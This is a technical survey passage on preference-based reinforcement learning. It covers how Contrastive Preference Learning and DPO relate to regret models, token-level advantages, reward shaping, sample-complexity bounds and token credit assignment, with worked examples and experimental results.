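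If every action has only one possible result, the values of the intermediate states cancel. Regret is then the value of the starting state minus both the total reward collected and the value of the final state. For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts 10 steps from its goal. After two steps towards the goal, it has lost 2 points and is 8 steps away, so the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. After two steps in the wrong direction, it has also lost 2 points but is 12 steps away, so the regret is 4. The partial returns are equal, but the regret model predicts that people will choose the steps towards the goal with probability $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98.

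Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to determine which policies are optimal, while preferences generated by partial return sometimes aren't. If the robot gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. But the difference in partial return between any two segments of equal length would stay the same, so comparing such segments couldn't show which reward is right.

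Luck causes a similar problem for partial return. If the safe option pays nothing, a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth taking, but one with equal chances of winning 9 or losing 10 is not. Ranking by partial return puts either gamble above the safe option if it wins and below it if it loses. Regret depends on the expected value of the decision rather than its outcome, so ranking by regret always puts the first gamble above the safe option and the second below it.

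To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The regret model predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over partial return is modest, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.57 for the choice that the person made, and a loss of 0.62 to about 0.54. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from these preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with small datasets, while both models led to them with large datasets.

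However, regret is hard to learn from because it depends on the optimal policy for the reward being learned. Each update to the reward therefore changes the optimal values. Knox and colleagues approximated these values with a method that worked for simple rewards in grid worlds, while CPL avoids calculating them.

### From advantage to log-probability

CPL assumes that the expert's ideal policy solves a maximum-entropy problem, which rewards a policy for keeping its options open:

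$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \big) \right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. In any one state, the optimal policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[ Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) \big],$$

where $Q^*$ now includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. This is the one-prompt problem behind DPO, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and no reference policy. The same algebra therefore gives a policy proportional to $e^{Q^*/\alpha}$, with a normaliser $Z(s)$, and a maximum of $\alpha \log Z(s)$. That maximum is by definition the value of the state, $V^*(s)$, so

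$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The normaliser that cancels between two responses in DPO does not appear in the last formula, because an advantage already has the state's value subtracted.

In the delivery robot example, the short corridor is worth 10 and the long corridor is worth 6. With $\alpha = 2$, the value of the junction is $2 \log(e^5 + e^3)$, or 10.25, which is slightly more than 10 because of the entropy bonus. The advantages are therefore −0.25 for the short corridor and −4.25 for the long one. The optimal policy takes the short corridor with probability 0.88 and the long one with probability 0.12. Multiplying the logarithms of these probabilities by $\alpha$ gives the same two advantages.

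Hejna and colleagues put this expression for the advantage into the regret model and replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training. For a preferred segment $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-) \right).$$

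A segment's score is the discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the actions in it. Training needs no reward model, no value function and no new behaviour from the robot, and the recorded behaviour can come from any policy. The segments in a pair have equal length, so the scores avoid the bias against long responses that affects summed log-probabilities in language models.

### What the theorems promise

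CPL's consistency result is that $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$ is always the optimal advantage for some reward. The proof uses $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$ itself as the reward. The maximum-entropy objective then equals minus $\alpha$ times a sum of KL divergences between a candidate policy and $\pi_\theta$, so it is highest when the two policies are the same.

A separate network for the advantage would have to satisfy $\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} = 1$ in every state, which is very hard to enforce when actions are continuous. Writing the advantage as $\alpha \log \pi(a|s)$ satisfies the condition automatically because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. This is also true of an untrained policy, so meeting the condition does not show that the reward is the right one.

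The convergence theorem is stronger but assumes much more. It shows that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy if annotators choose exactly as the regret model predicts, with the usual noise, if unlimited comparisons cover all possible segments of the chosen length, and if the policy is flexible enough to fit them.

At the lowest possible loss, the policy reproduces every preference probability, so the difference in score between any two segments equals the true difference in advantage. If two segments are identical except for their last action, the terms for the shared steps cancel, so the policy must have the right difference in advantage between those two actions. This fixes all the advantages in that state up to a common constant, which must be zero because both the learned and the true probabilities add up to 1. The printed proof in Hejna and colleagues instead sums over the last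 action, which works only if $\gamma = 1$. The argument from paired segments holds for any positive discount factor that training and annotators share.

The theorem recovers a policy and its advantages, but many different rewards can share them. Hejna and colleagues show, for example, that a reward and its optimal advantage function lead to the same optimal policy. So the implicit score of a CPL policy indicates how good an action is compared with the alternatives in that state, but not whether the action itself earned reward or only led to a better state.

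The advantages in the theorem also differ slightly from those of Knox and colleagues. Under ordinary regret, an optimal action has an advantage of zero. In the maximum-entropy version, a state with ten equally good actions gives each of them an advantage of $-\alpha \log 10$, or −0.23 with $\alpha = 0.1$. Over 64 such steps this adds up to −14.7, whereas a segment through states with only one sensible action would total close to zero. CPL's model then predicts that people will almost always prefer the segment with fewer good options, although neither contains a mistake. This prediction seems unintended, and it is hard to believe of real annotators.

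### DPO as the one-step case

If an episode ends after one action, there is no next state, so the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. If both actions are also taken from the same state, $V^*(s)$ cancels and the regret model becomes the Bradley-Terry model that DPO uses. CPL without a reference policy is then equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference policy.

Hejna and colleagues obtain DPO in its usual form by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The advantage becomes $\alpha \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and each log-probability in the loss becomes a log-ratio. The result is exactly the DPO loss when the segments have length one and start from the same state, and it generalises DPO to many steps when they are longer.

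The regret and partial-return models agree beyond the one-step case. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that they give identical predictions whenever two segments have the same starting state, run to the end of the episode and involve no random transitions. Complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, so DPO's success on them is not evidence for either model of human choice.

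### Actions that no comparison covers

Like DPO, CPL does not constrain the policy where there are no comparisons. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. Annotators compare only actions 1 and 2 and choose each equally often. The loss is lowest whenever these two actions have equal probability, so the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both reach the minimum of 0.69. The second policy usually takes action 3, which nobody has evaluated. This can be worse for a robot than for a language model, since an unfamiliar action can lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy has even less data to guide it.

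To break the tie, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \lambda \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-) \right).$$

They call this a bias regulariser. Without it, raising the log-probability of both segments by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The regulariser counts the preferred segment's increase in full but only part of the rejected segment's, so the loss falls. In the three-action example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

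The regulariser matters even more for continuous actions. In the main robot experiments, the policy outputs an average action with a fixed spread, and Hejna and colleagues compute the log-probability as minus the squared distance from this average to the recorded action. Suppose the data contain a single comparison in a single state, with a preferred action of 1 and a rejected action of 0. If the policy outputs $m$, the difference in scores is proportional to $-(m-1)^2 + m^2 = 2m - 1$. This grows without limit as $m$ increases, so training would push the policy ever further past the preferred action. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the expression becomes $-(m-1)^2 + 0.5m^2$, which peaks at $m = 2$, so the policy still overshoots the preferred action, but by a limited amount.

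The convergence theorem covers only the loss without the regulariser, so it does not apply to the main experiments, which used $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\lambda$ below 1, a policy that matches the annotators' probabilities exactly does not in general have the lowest loss. Giving up this guarantee seems reasonable, since the theorem needs unlimited data and the regulariser exists because data are scarce.

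### The 2023 experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening doors and pressing buttons. They trained policies with a target success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and cut the episodes into segments of 64 steps. The "dense" datasets had 2,500 segments with a label for every possible pair. The "sparse" datasets had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment used once.

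The main baseline was preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the recorded data. A simpler baseline trained the policy to imitate all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table shows success rates in percent with sparse labels, for policies that received object positions directly as numbers.

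| Task | Policy behind the data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 |

CPL beat P-IQL in five of the six tasks, though its leads in Drawer Open and Plate Slide were smaller than the reported uncertainty. With dense labels, it beat P-IQL in all six, by 8 to 13 points. It also beat imitation in every comparison in the table, by 8 to 30 points. The imitation baseline was trained on the same preferred segments, so most of this gain must come from the contrast with rejected ones.

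The results were closer when the policies learned from camera images. CPL did best on four tasks with dense labels and roughly tied with P-IQL overall with sparse ones. But CPL trained faster, taking 10.2 hours on one graphics processor against 16.5 for P-IQL. Its model also had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million, because P-IQL also has to learn a reward function and two value functions. Hejna and colleagues also ran PPO on the state-based tasks. It collected 3.84 million additional steps of experience, three times as many as the sparse datasets contained, but did not consistently beat CPL.

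Some choices in the evaluation may have helped CPL. Each reported score is the peak of an averaged learning curve, which assumes that a developer can stop training at about the right moment. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that supervised methods such as CPL overfit easily. In a test with more comparisons per segment, CPL improved in all tasks but one, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. But P-IQL's settings were tuned on 10,000 comparisons and stayed fixed as the number grew, and its reward model had begun to underfit, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

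The labels are a more serious concern, since no person provided them. Hejna and colleagues trained an oracle policy with a 100% success rate and used its value estimates to calculate which segment had less regret, so the labels were generated according to the preference model that CPL assumes. P-IQL assumes partial return, so it fitted the labels with the wrong model and learned something closer to an advantage than a reward. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should not hurt P-IQL, because using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and may even make learning easier.

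The oracle's labels also depended on how a segment's regret was estimated, although the several methods are equivalent in theory. One method adds up the oracle's log-probabilities, using the identity at the heart of CPL. In the four tasks where Hejna and colleagues compared the methods, it agreed with the labels they finally used on only 61% to 74% of comparisons. An oracle can evidently solve a task every time without its log-probabilities being accurate advantages for the clumsy behaviour in the data. CPL therefore did well with labels that fit its assumptions only loosely, which is some evidence of its robustness.

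Contrastive Preference Learning also used real human preferences, but only 100 or 500 per dataset, for two simulated bodies that learn to walk or hop. Because that was too few to train on directly, the researchers fitted a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. This avoids a reward for individual steps, but the policy still depends on a learned model of people's preferences.

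The results were mixed. On a dataset that included expert hopping, CPL scored 109.1, against 88.6 for P-IQL and 86.7 for Preference Transformer, a method with a more elaborate reward model. On one of the walking datasets it scored only 48.3, while the other two scored 71.6 and 76.6. On the remaining two datasets it scored close to Preference Transformer and above P-IQL. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result arose because a single person labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not resemble regret, but they did not test this explanation.

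### Behaviour cloning before CPL

In most of the MetaWorld experiments, Hejna and colleagues trained the policy by behaviour cloning before applying the CPL loss, following the usual recipe for language models. The October 2023 version of *Contrastive Preference Learning* reported that this "tends to improve results". The later version withdraws that general claim and reports that cloning helped in some cases and hurt in others. Its appendix compares learning curves with and without cloning on the six state-based tasks with dense labels, and notes that performance can be higher without it. The experiments with human preferences did not use cloning.

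This is an early sign that a direct preference method may not need a supervised stage, but the result doesn't transfer easily to language models. The cloning data were the preference segments, both preferred and rejected, from policies that succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time, so cloning taught the robot to imitate mediocre policies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model normally uses answers selected for quality, so it can add information that the comparisons lack. On the other hand, a language model that skips SFT has at least been pretrained, whereas a robot policy that skips cloning starts from an untrained network.

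The training budget also complicates the comparison. In the state-based runs, cloning took the first 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps. At any later point on the learning curve, a cloned policy has had 200,000 fewer steps of preference training than one that started with CPL. Some of the advantage of skipping cloning could come from those extra steps.

Hejna and colleagues suggest that cloning helps when staying close to the recorded behaviour matters, particularly when unfamiliar actions do damage. If that is right, cloning and the bias regulariser partly serve the same purpose, and cloning may add little when the regulariser is already in use. They also tried two other ways to keep the policy near the data. One adds a cloning term to the CPL loss, so that imitation continues throughout preference training. The other first clones a reference policy and then uses log-ratios to it. They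 chose the bias regulariser for the main experiments because it performed best.

### Whose regret, and over what horizon?

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is plausible for opening a drawer but less so for tasks the annotator could not do. It also assumes that they care more about the quality of decisions than about lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either regret or partial return, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up the idea of influencing people to match a preference model, in addition to fitting the model to them. It lists CPL among the benefits of the regret model because CPL removes the need to recompute optimal values, but it still considers partial return attractive for its simplicity and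 the large body of work built on it.

Annotators must also share the discount factor used in training. A person who cares only about the next few seconds and one who thinks about the whole task can disagree about the same two clips without either being wrong. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a discount factor would be hard to explain to annotators. They set it to 1 for CPL in their experiments and suggest that a later version might learn it from the data.

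*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises a different objection, that CPL scores every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, although the recorded behaviour came from worse ones. When a segment turns out badly because the robot's policy was poor, CPL may treat the outcome as chance in the environment. The paper calls this likelihood mismatch. It defines regret by what the actual policy would achieve, labels each segment with the policy that produced it, and adds a loss term for the long-term difference between that policy and the optimal one.

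The objection depends on what annotators expect to happen after the clip ends. Suppose the delivery robot often gets stuck in the short corridor, so that a turn into it is worth 10 to a perfect robot but only 5 to this one. The long corridor is worth 6 to both. An annotator who knows the robot's habits would prefer the turn into the long corridor, and CPL would wrongly treat that turn as the better one for a perfect robot too. If the annotator instead assumed that the robot would act perfectly after the turn, they would prefer the short corridor, and CPL would learn the correct preference. The objection identifies a real ambiguity in the regret model, but without evidence on how people think about such clips, it is unclear how often the ambiguity does harm.

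The problem with chance does not arise when transitions are deterministic, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for language models. It argues that regret is still useful there because it explains preferences between unfinished chains of reasoning, which have not yet earned any reward. The paper replaces the log-probability in the regret model with the log-ratio to a reference policy, as in the KL version of CPL.

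Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, also build on that version. Their method, PRESA, is for robots that must avoid dangerous behaviour as well as do what people prefer. Besides the comparisons, it uses labels marking each segment as safe or unsafe. PRESA adds up the policy's log-ratios along each segment and constrains the sum to be above the data average for safe segments and below it for unsafe ones, while the CPL loss fits the preferences. In simulated control tasks, it outperformed methods that first learn separate models of reward and danger, and some that had access to the true values of both.

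## DPO token by token: implicit rewards as advantages

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) treats each token as an action instead and arrives at the same loss. Each token's log-ratio is then an optimal advantage, much as the log-probability of each robot action is in contrastive preference learning (CPL). A model trained only on judgements of whole responses would then contain a score for each token in them. In theory these scores follow exactly from the policy, but it is less clear that they identify the tokens that made a response good or bad.

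### The Bellman equation and the telescoping sum

In the token-level MDP, $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the next token, which may receive a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The policy maximises the total reward minus the usual KL penalty, which now applies at every token.

The Bellman equation links the value of an action to the value of the state that follows it. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the equation needs no average over next states:

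$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

where the value of a finished text is zero. As in CPL, the solution has the same form as DPO's, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and inserting the Bellman equation gives

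$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The middle expression is the optimal advantage. When we add up the right-hand side over a whole response, every intermediate value appears twice, with a plus for the token that leads to the state and a minus for the token that leaves it. The sum telescopes, and only the starting value remains:

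$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

The starting value is the normaliser term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, from the old derivation. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses to the same prompt and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The new derivation therefore lets us interpret a DPO model differently without changing how it is trained.

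Rafailov and colleagues define $Q^*$ slightly differently. They include the reference's log-probability, so the raw scores from which a language model computes its token probabilities are Q-values. They prove that each such Q-function corresponds to exactly one token reward by working backwards from the ends of texts, using the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier state. Every language model, even an untrained one, is therefore optimal for some reward.

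### A two-token example

Suppose each response has two tokens, each either a or b, the reference model gives both tokens probability one half at every step, and $\beta = 1$. The response "aa" receives a final reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, and the other three responses receive 0.

After a first a, the next token gives a reward of $\ln 3$ or 0, so the value is $\ln(\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1) = \ln 2$. After a first b, the value is 0 because the reward can only be 0. The value at the start is $\ln(\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 1) = \ln(3/2)$. The differences between these values give the token rewards.

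| Response | Final reward | Optimal probability | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.099 | 1/2 | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| ab | 0 | 1/6 | 0.288 | −0.693 | −0.405 |
| ba | 0 | 1/6 | −0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| bb | 0 | 1/6 | −0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |

In "aa", the first a has an advantage of $\ln 2 - \ln(3/2) = \ln(4/3)$ and the second has an advantage of $\ln 3 - \ln 2 = \ln(3/2)$. They add up to $\ln 2$, the final reward of $\ln 3$ minus the starting value of $\ln(3/2)$.

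The responses "ab" and "ba" have the same final reward and the same total, but they lose the reward at different tokens. In "ab", the first token was a good start, but the second ruled out a reward. In "ba", the first token had already ruled it out, so the second could not make the outcome worse. Here, this credit assignment follows from rewards for complete responses alone.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

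In the example, the reward came only with the last token. Suppose instead that the reward was 1 point for a first "a", 0.099 for a second "a", and −1 for a "b" after the first "a". Every response would have the same total reward as before, so annotators would make the same choices and the optimal policy would not change.

This is a case of potential-based shaping. One picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

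$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms telescope just as the values did. If the potential is zero at the end of every text, a response's total reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. The one-step view has no intermediate states, so shaping reduces to the prompt-only shift that DPO ignores, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

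The DPO log-ratio is a shaped version of the true reward, with $V^*$ as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues extend the DPO paper's theorem about equivalent rewards to token rewards, so DPO can represent the preferences that any token reward produces. Among equivalent rewards, the log-ratio is the one for which every state has a value of zero. A token's log-ratio therefore measures how much the token improved the response's prospects under the optimal policy. Like a CPL score, it does not show whether the token itself received any reward, and this cannot be learned from comparisons of whole responses, however many are collected.

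A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reference also caps each token's reward at $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is about 0.001 for a token with reference probability 0.99 and about 0.30 for one with probability 0.05. The reward has no lower bound. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already made an essential token very likely, its reward can't rise much above zero. Token rewards therefore measure what preference training changed rather than how much each token matters to the answer.

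### Random observations and different starting points

The cancellation needs each action to have a single possible result. This is true of plain text but not of every agent that searches the web or talks to a user. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) works out what remains otherwise. A log-ratio then contains the *expected* value of the next state, whereas the response continues from the state that actually occurred. The total reward equals the sum of the log-ratios plus the starting value plus an extra term,

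$$\sum_t \Big( V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big] \Big),$$

which measures luck.

For example, suppose an agent sends the same search query twice. One search returns a useful page, which raises the expected reward to 2, and the other returns an error, which lowers it to 0. Both results were equally likely, so the luck terms are $+1$ and $-1$. If nothing the agent writes afterwards affects the reward, the two runs have the same log-ratios under the correct policy, which implies a preference of 50%. Annotators who judge by outcomes would prefer the lucky run 88% of the time. Training with the DPO loss can fit this preference only by changing the probabilities of what the agent wrote after the search, even though that text didn't affect the reward.

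The paper avoids the problem by covering only mathematics with a code interpreter, where the code determines the output, so the luck term is zero. The ordinary loss is then valid as long as it counts only the tokens the model wrote, not the interpreter's messages. CPL's regret model already allows for random results.

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) make the broader objection that DPO's normaliser depends on the current state and therefore cannot cancel over several turns. But they apply the one-step formula, with its immediate reward, to every turn. If Q-values replace the immediate reward, the normalisers do cancel whenever results are deterministic. The objection is sound for random environments, where they concede that no loss can optimise the objective exactly.

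The alternative, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, and normalises for the length of the interaction. This gives early turns more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten turns, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. DMPO did better than the baselines in simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, which suggests the weighting is useful even if the case for it is partly overstated.

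The second requirement is a shared starting state. In the two-token example, suppose annotators saw only the last token of "ab" and the last token of "bb". Both earn zero reward, so annotators should be indifferent. But the log-ratios are −0.693 and 0, because choosing b after a gives up the chance of a higher reward, and DPO would predict a 67% preference for the second. State values do not cancel when the comparison is between continuations of different texts, or between texts that stop halfway.

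### How many comparisons the theory needs

Unlimited comparisons covering every response would completely determine the token rewards in the example. With limited data, how well the rewards are determined depends on the comparisons' coverage of possible responses and the size of the reward differences.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove an upper bound for DPO. After $n$ comparisons, the trained policy falls short of the best one, in terms of reward minus KL penalty, by at most an amount of order

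$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $V_{\max}$ is the range of possible total rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which any candidate policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic, the candidates include the optimal policy, and log-ratios are no larger than $V_{\max}/\beta$.

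The exponential factor makes the bound grow quickly with the reward range. Doubling the range from 1 to 2 makes the bound about 15 times as large, so the same guarantee needs about 218 times as many comparisons. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model rather than their method of proof. Under that model, a reward gap of 5 produces the expected choice 99.3% of the time and a gap of 6 does so 99.8% of the time, so telling the two gaps apart takes a great many labels.

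The bound improves on earlier ones because $C$ compares single steps instead of entire trajectories. For example, a robot might pass 20 junctions, each with two corridors that both lead to the next junction. If the recorded robot chose at random, any fixed route is about a million times rarer in the data than under a policy that always takes it. But each turn is only twice as rare, so $C$ is 2. Language models do not benefit from this because different texts never merge into the same state. The last state contains the whole response, so $C$ is as large as it would be for complete trajectories.

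The same paper proves that, with good coverage, whole-trajectory labels need no more data than step-by-step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. It also proves that the advantage function of any policy is a safe reward for individual steps, whereas Q-values can lead to a poor policy. This supports reading DPO's token scores as advantages, but the proofs guarantee only the performance of the final policy, not the accuracy of each token's score.

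### The test with altered summaries

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit assignment in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries, with its SFT version as the reference. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false salary and job title stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even though the first was already in the context. Two other posts gave similar results, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the wrong words.

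The test is suggestive, but it consists of only a few pictures and doesn't measure how often the method succeeds. The researchers call it qualitative and ask for larger studies. They also chose obvious factual errors, which are easier to locate than a weak argument or an unhelpful tone.

Beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones, provides less direct evidence. The telescoping sum implies that searching for a probable text under the optimal policy is the same as searching for one with a high reward minus the penalty. With five beams, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, it fell and the summaries became extremely long, as one would expect if the search were exploiting errors in a learned reward. A model trained with PPO behaved similarly, with its best results at two beams, so the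 pattern doesn't show that DPO is especially good at assigning credit.

Later checks gave mixed results. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares an instruction-tuned model's token probabilities with and without a description of a user in the prompt, and finds that the changes concentrate on words related to the description. This shows that the difference between two policies can be well localised, but the difference here came from a prompt, not from preference training. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the token rewards of a DPO model for a pair of responses and judges them imprecise. The paper's own variant, DPO-BMC, also separated whole responses better, with an average margin of 0.74 on held-out pairs against 0.54 for DPO.

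The two-token example shows how such imprecision can arise. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of "aa" with "bb", and annotators choose "aa" three times in four. The optimal policy from the table fits these choices perfectly, and so do two others. One picks "a" as the first token with probability 3/4 and then picks the second token at random, which puts all the credit on the first token. The other picks the first token at random and then picks "a" as the second with probability 3/4, regardless of the first, which puts all the credit on the second token. All three policies have the same margin and loss. With real data, the model's pretraining and shared parameters determine which of these solutions it learns, and the loss does not favour the one that people would find meaningful.

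### Token rewards during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token rewards during a DPO run. They ranked tokens by the absolute size of their log-ratios and compared the top fifth early in training with the top fifth at the end. The two sets overlapped by 56%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Much of the final ranking was therefore already present early in training, although almost half of the top-ranked tokens changed.

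Earlier work had found that DPO gives too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training, since the ranking of tokens gradually settles. Their data do not establish this, because later checkpoints are bound to have rankings closer to the final one, and the final ranking could still favor punctuation over facts.

They also measured the noise in each token's reward as its variance over the second half of training. This variance was much higher where the reference was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The limit on positive rewards probably explains part of this, because the probability of a token that the reference already predicts confidently has little room to rise.

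Their method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio in the loss by a weight that changes during training. They show that under independent noise, the ideal weight is proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by its noise variance. If two tokens have equal rewards, the one with twice the variance should get half the weight. The true rewards are unknown, so a small network learns the weights from the current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. The weights average 1 in each response.

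The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. The first two columns are percentage win rates on chat benchmarks, as decided by an AI judge, and MT-Bench is an average rating out of 10. "Frozen weights" means the researchers calculated the weights once, early in training.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
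| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| DPO with frozen token weights | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The gain over frozen weights suggests that the changing log-ratios contain useful information. But the drop on MT-Bench is large, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain it. With unequal weights, the state values in the telescoping sum no longer cancel exactly, so the loss only approximates the objective it is derived from.

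Other researchers get token weights from other sources. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, warn that a model still in training is an unreliable guide to which tokens matter, because it will emphasise what it has already learned. For models that describe images, they compare the model's predictions for a clear and a blurred image and increase the weight of tokens that the model seems to be predicting from language alone. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) adds a risk score for each token to the ordinary DPO loss. The number of such corrections suggests that few researchers trust the plain log-ratios to distribute credit well.

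### Scoring unfinished solutions

In mathematics, one can test token credit against facts, since a solution is right or wrong and a mistake happens at a particular step. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Step labels take a lot of work to produce. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, writes several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the correct answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model.

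They obtain step scores without step labels. They train a model on whether whole solutions are correct, with the log-ratio to a reference as the reward, and then read off the log-ratio of each unfinished solution. Their main proposition is that this prefix score equals an exponential average of the final reward over the reference's possible continuations:

$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}.$$

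In the two-token example, when the first token is a, the final log-ratios are 0.693 and −0.405. Their ordinary average is 0.144 and their maximum is 0.693. Their exponential average is 0.288, the same as the first token's log-ratio in the table. The exponential average always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, closer to the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and to the maximum when $\beta$ is small.

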